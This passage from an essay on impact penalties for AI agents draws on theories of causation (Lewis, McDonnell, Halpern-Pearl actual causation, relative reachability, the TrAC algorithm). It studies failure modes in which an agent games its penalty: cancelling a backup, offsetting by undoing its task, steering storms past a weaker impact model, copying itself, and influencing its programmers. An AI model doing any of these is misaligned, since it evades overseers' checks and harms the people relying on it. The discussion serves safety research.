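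According to theories on which causes raise the probability of their effects, the butterfly's flap did not cause the tornado, but according to some versions of the counterfactual theory, it did. Park concludes that there is no correct answer. "Cause" can mean either dependence or predictable dependence, and the two almost always occur together in daily life. Park follows Woodward in thinking that the concept of a cause is useful because it helps people control things, and nobody can prevent tornadoes by controlling butterflies.

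Park's analysis assumes deterministic classical physics and a simple form of chaos, and the probabilities become exactly equal only after an infinite time. But a designer needs only approximate equality. The designer also does not have to settle what "cause" means, since the penalty can use probabilities whether or not the agent caused the storm.

Ignoring very small influences may not be enough. David Lewis (2000), in *Causation as Influence*, considered a similar idea in explaining why Suzy's rock, and not Billy's, broke the bottle. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle slightly later and in a slightly different way. But if every such difference made something a cause, the shattering would have far too many causes. Even the gravity of a distant planet slightly changes the path of Suzy's rock, as does the gravity of Billy's rock.

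Lewis's first reply is that people may ignore negligible differences, just as they call a box empty when it contains some dust. This reply is not quite enough, because if the two throws are nearly identical, Suzy's could make as little difference as the planet does. He therefore considers changes to the details of each throw. If Suzy throws a heavier rock or aims at the bottle's neck, the bottle shatters differently. The same changes to Billy's throw make almost no difference. Lewis calls this pattern influence and says it comes in degrees.

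A penalty could give more weight to stronger influence, which would deal with the planet and the bottle but not the weather. As Park points out, changing almost anything about today's atmosphere changes next month's weather a great deal, so on Lewis's account practically every earlier weather event influences every later one.

Lewis's account includes the harm from cancelling a backup. The longer version of *Causation as Influence* treats a flow of energy or momentum as one case of influence, in which a little more at an early stage would mean a little more later. Influence can also exist with nothing relevant between cause and effect, as in Hall's example of the escort pilot and the bomber. In *Causation, influence, and effluence*, Schaffer argues that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation and that physical connection is the missing part. But requiring physical connection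 would again exempt cancelling a backup from the penalty.

McDonnell's *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* argues that philosophers have been confusing contributing to an event with making a difference to whether it happens. Suppose a dog barks in the distance as Suzy's rock hits a window. The sound makes the glass vibrate and very slightly changes how it breaks. The bark therefore contributes to the breaking, but it makes no difference to whether the window breaks. Similarly, in McDonnell's tennis example, tension made John McEnroe serve awkwardly but did not make him serve.

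McDonnell does not say which concept philosophers should analyze, but a designer has to choose which difference matters, for example whether the disk fails at all or whether it fails at a particular second. That choice depends on people's interests, but once it is made, which events made the difference is an objective question.

### Broad outcomes and the agent's own beliefs

Armstrong and Levinstein try to make this choice without listing everything people value. They take their long list of broad variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and group together all possible worlds in which these variables have the same values. This is coarse-graining. The impact is the largest change in the probability of any group:

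$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

X means the AI is turned on, ¬X means it isn't, and V_w is the list of values in world w. The comparison needs the grouping because every fully detailed world either contains a running AI or doesn't, and so has zero probability under one of the two conditions.

To give the "off" case a clear meaning, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that the start signal passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They use ordinary conditional probabilities for simplicity, but add that a counterfactual comparison might be better for measuring what turning on the AI would cause.

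Their reason for using probabilities is close to Park's point about butterflies. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. Because the voter had apricots instead of biscuits, Alice wins instead of Bob. The effect is large, but they think it shouldn't count as high impact, since many minor events could have swung such an election. They think only changes that someone could have predicted beforehand should count.

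To apply the formula to the server, suppose the agent doesn't know that the main disk will fail, only that 0.4% of such disks fail in a given week. The watched variables are whether the data are lost and whether a storm hits the town. The storm has the same probability under every option, so it adds nothing to R. The probability of losing the data is almost zero under A and B, because there will be a copy, and 0.004 under C. With inaction as the baseline, R is about 0 for B and 0.004 for C.

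At λ = 20, C scores 9.92 and B scores 10, so the agent makes the right choice, but a bonus of 0.1 for finishing quickly would reverse it. Raising λ to 10,000 lowers C's score to −30 and leaves B's at 10, so here a strong penalty protects the data without paralyzing the agent. This works only because the list omits the temporary files. If it included them, deleting them would change the probabilities far more than cancelling the backup does. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that a very long and varied list will stop an AI from gaining great power, which is a different aim from protecting a particular set of files.

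The order of the calculation also matters. In an earlier post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Stuart Armstrong says to estimate the probabilities with and without the action separately, then subtract one from the other. Suppose a single hurricane will hit one of 1,000 towns, with equal chances, whatever the agent does. Each town's probability of being hit is 0.001 with or without the action, so every difference is zero. But if the agent instead estimates how many towns will have a different outcome, the answer is about two, the town hit if it acts and the town hit if it doesn't. The agent would then incur a penalty for moving the hurricane, even though it has no idea where the hurricane would go.

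Estimating the probabilities separately also partly addresses the concern raised on Arbital about poison in a river. Suppose the poison raises each of 1,000 residents' chance of illness from 1% to 3%. The agent can't say who will fall ill, but the differences add up to 20 additional expected cases. The method still misses the harm if the agent doesn't know the substance is poisonous.

In the comments on the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that an AI with a coarse-grained penalty would try to cancel out its own butterfly effects. It might use nanotechnology on a massive scale to make the world develop as it would have without the AI. Paul Christiano replies that if the AI's task is worth at most 1 point and it can always do nothing, it won't accept an expected penalty greater than 1. If using nanotechnology that way reliably incurs a penalty above 1, the AI will do nothing instead.

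Yudkowsky then asks how this deals with the butterfly effect, since even the switching of transistors eventually affects the weather. Christiano answers that the penalty depends on what the AI believes. If moving electrons one way rather than another doesn't change its estimate of any particular outcome, the penalty is close to zero. He suggests a simple model in which a hurricane occurs if an odd number out of a million small events occur. Changing one event always changes the outcome, but it barely changes the probability estimated by someone who is unsure about many of the others. Even with only 1,000 independent events and 99% confidence about each of the others, changing one would shift the probability of a hurricane by only about two parts in a billion.

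This seems to work well for the weather, but it doesn't help with large effects that the AI can foresee. A commenter, Wedrifid, describes an AI that is asked whether a certain computer program ever stops. The AI realizes that its answer would prove a theorem, which would lead to a new source of energy and a very different future. Refusing to answer might reveal even more. In Yudkowsky's version, the answer leads a researcher to break up with a partner, and the AI "moves heaven and Earth" to reunite them. In both cases the AI has a reason to take drastic action to cancel the effect of an ordinary one.

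Christiano's own proposal is narrower and would penalize only impact on the world outside a sealed box over the next hour. People would then read a short answer, with everything else in the box already destroyed. Yudkowsky asks whether the safety comes from these restrictions rather than from measuring impact. Christiano describes the proposal as a formal way of saying "stay in the box" and is more doubtful about a measure that would let an AI do generally useful work.

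An AI might also cause butterfly effects on purpose. With a good enough weather model, an agent could run the server's fan at the right moment to send a storm toward a city. A penalty based on the agent's own beliefs would count this plan, because the agent expects it to make the storm more likely. But a designer might leave out butterfly effects by measuring impact with a weaker model than the agent uses to plan. The agent could then have a large impact through the weather without being penalized. At present, it is hard to imagine an agent doing this a month or more ahead. As Park says, choosing the weather that far in advance would take extraordinary powers of prediction as well as control.

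### Interference, offsetting and delay

The difference condition always needs a baseline, and a poorly chosen one can reward unwanted behavior. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* shows this with learning agents in small grid worlds.

One option is to compare the world with its starting state. In the paper's sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer, who will eat it. The agent only has to reach a goal square. But eating the sushi irreversibly changes the world from its starting state, so an agent penalized for such changes pushes the dish off the belt. In the paper's terms, this is interference. On the server, there is no copy of the project's data at the start. The backup job would write one to the second disk, so the penalty would favor cancelling the job, which keeps the disk closer to its starting state but is the only option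 that loses the data.

Another option is to compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. The agent then incurs no penalty for the customer's meal or the backup job. But suppose a vase is moving toward the end of a belt, where it will fall and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting it back on the belt after collecting the reward, which is called offsetting. Similarly, the server agent could free the disk space for the morning check and then fill the disk with junk. In Arbital's example, an AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it would have been.

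Offsetting can be good. For example, an agent that restarts a backup it cancelled by mistake is returning the world to the baseline. But the penalty treats undoing a mistake and undoing the task as equally good.

The paper's preferred baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action only. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes it, so it gains nothing by reversing the change later. But a comparison made straight after the action misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at that moment. By the time it breaks, the baseline also has the vase on the belt, so the breakage adds no penalty. On the server, a comparison right after C would show a changed setting and no lost data.

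To include delayed effects, the paper compares two futures, one after the action and one after doing nothing, with the agent inactive from then on in both. The comparison is made at every later step, with less weight on later ones. With a discount of 1% an hour, everything from a week onward has about 18% of the total weight, so the loss of the data would count only partly. The designer can choose a smaller discount to give later effects more weight, but the prediction then has to extend further ahead.

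The measure of difference needs care as well. An agent that only has to keep the baseline state reachable gets the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability instead measures the average loss of options:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Here s_t is the current state, s′_t is the baseline state, S is the set of all states, and R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. In the grid worlds, this measure and attainable utility preservation both avoided interference, offsetting and insensitivity to the amount of damage when used with the stepwise baseline. The paper does not claim a complete solution, since there may be bad incentives it doesn't cover.

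Relative reachability still depends on how the designer describes the server. Suppose a state records only whether the data are readable and whether the folder of temporary files exists, and nobody can recreate either once it is gone. There are four states, all reachable under A. A week later, B has made the two states with the folder unreachable, and C has made the two states with readable data unreachable, so both have an impact of 0.5. If the state instead lists each of the 40,000 temporary files separately, B makes nearly all states unreachable and its impact rises to almost 1. C's impact remains 0.5, so the agent cancels the backup.

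Describing states in terms of molecules would cause the opposite problem. No agent could put the air into one exact arrangement, so almost every state would already be unreachable, and neither option would appear to reduce what the agent could reach.

Arbital describes a further incentive to keep the world from changing. An AI that will perform many tasks might build a weather-control system during the first one. This wouldn't undo the disturbance it has already caused, but its later actions would no longer change the weather and so would incur smaller penalties. The AI might also influence its programmers to give it tasks with less impact. Judging each task separately removes the AI's reason to plan for later tasks, but it also leaves the AI no reason to avoid doing things in one task that lower its penalties in the next.

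### When another agent would have done the same

One example is an AI that builds a backup of itself. According to Arbital, the backup may appear to have no impact at first, because the two systems together do only what the AI would have done alone. From the next task on, neither counts the result as its own impact, because each has the other as a backup.

The link condition has no effect on the combined penalty in the case where it seems most useful. For example, the first agent cancels the nightly backup, but a second agent would have cancelled it otherwise. The data would have been lost either way, so D is 0 and the first agent receives no penalty. A record of the signals inside the server would show whose command changed the setting, but this doesn't affect the score because the combined penalty requires both a link and a nonzero D. If a link alone were enough, the first agent would be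 penalized for changing the setting, but also for every molecule it warmed and every log entry it created.

Definitions of actual causation, which say what caused a particular event, offer a better way to use the record. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, use one that the computer scientist Joseph Halpern developed from earlier work with Judea Pearl. It starts with a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable's value in terms of the variables it directly depends on. An action X is an actual cause of an outcome if:

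1. Both the action and the outcome occurred.
2. The outcome would not have occurred if X had been different and some set of other variables, possibly empty, had kept their actual values.
3. X includes nothing unnecessary, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

In the rock-throwing case, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was an actual cause. The same method works for the two server agents:

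| Case | First agent cancels? | Second agent cancels? | Backup runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | yes | no | no |
| Change only the first agent's action | no | yes | no |
| Change it and hold the second agent's action fixed | no | no | yes |

The last row shows that the first agent's command was an actual cause of the missing copy. Since a copy would have saved the data, the command was also an actual cause of the loss. The definition doesn't require a process from the command to the loss, so it covers prevention as well as backups. Processes are still useful as evidence because they help establish the facts to hold fixed, such as that the second agent never sent a command.

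Lewis's idea of influence gives a similar result when two commands arrive together. In his example, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!", and the soldiers obey the major because he outranks the sergeant. Changing the major's order would change what they do, while changing the sergeant's would not. Likewise, if an administrator and an agent both tell the server to cancel the backup, and the server always follows the administrator over the agent, only the administrator's command has influence.

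If the server would obey either of two agents and both send the command, their actions together are an actual cause under the definition that Woydt and colleagues use, but neither action is one alone. McDonnell discusses a firing squad in which any one of eight shots would have killed the prisoner. Each shooter contributed, but none alone determined whether the prisoner died. A designer would have to divide the penalty between the agents or penalize each of them for taking part.

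The definition also needs a baseline when used as a penalty. It allows any alternative action, not just inaction, so the agent could again be to blame for not replacing the worn bearing. To avoid this, the designer could allow only one alternative, such as doing nothing. Whether the agent interferes or offsets would then depend on which outcomes the designer penalizes and when.

### Finding every actual cause

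Checking one suspected cause is easier than finding them all. Woydt and colleagues' algorithm, TrAC, works backward from the outcome. For the broken bottle, it follows the equations back to earlier variables and collects every combination of values compatible with a whole bottle. It then tests sets of earlier variables, splitting each set into a possible cause and facts to hold fixed. They prove that TrAC finds every actual cause and nothing else, and describe it as the first method to do so, since earlier methods found a single cause or lacked such a guarantee.

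The number of tests can grow very quickly because each earlier variable can be part of the suspected cause, stay fixed at its actual value, or be left alone. With *a* earlier variables, there can be up to about 3ᵃ tests, or about 14 million for 15 variables. In practice the algorithm can skip most of the sets, and it skipped over 97% on average in all but the sparsest of the larger models.

Woydt and colleagues tested TrAC on 390 random models with 3 to 15 true-or-false variables. It finished all of them on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory and was typically more than ten times faster than a brute-force search. Methods that look for only one cause were even faster. With 16 variables, TrAC ran out of memory. Each extra variable doubles the number of combinations, so doubling the memory would allow only about one more variable.

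A model of the server with 40,000 separate files is therefore far too large for the algorithm, but the backup case needs only a handful of variables: each agent's command, whether the backup runs, whether the main disk fails and whether someone can read the data. The algorithm also needs complete equations with no feedback loops, and it can't show that the backup matters if the model doesn't include it.

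Actual causation also doesn't remove butterfly effects by itself. If someone could write exact equations for the fan, the air and next month's storm, the fan's setting could be an actual cause of the storm. A practical model avoids this by leaving out the molecules or by giving the storm the same probability under every setting. The algorithm can't yet handle such probabilities, and Woydt and colleagues list this among the most pressing open problems.
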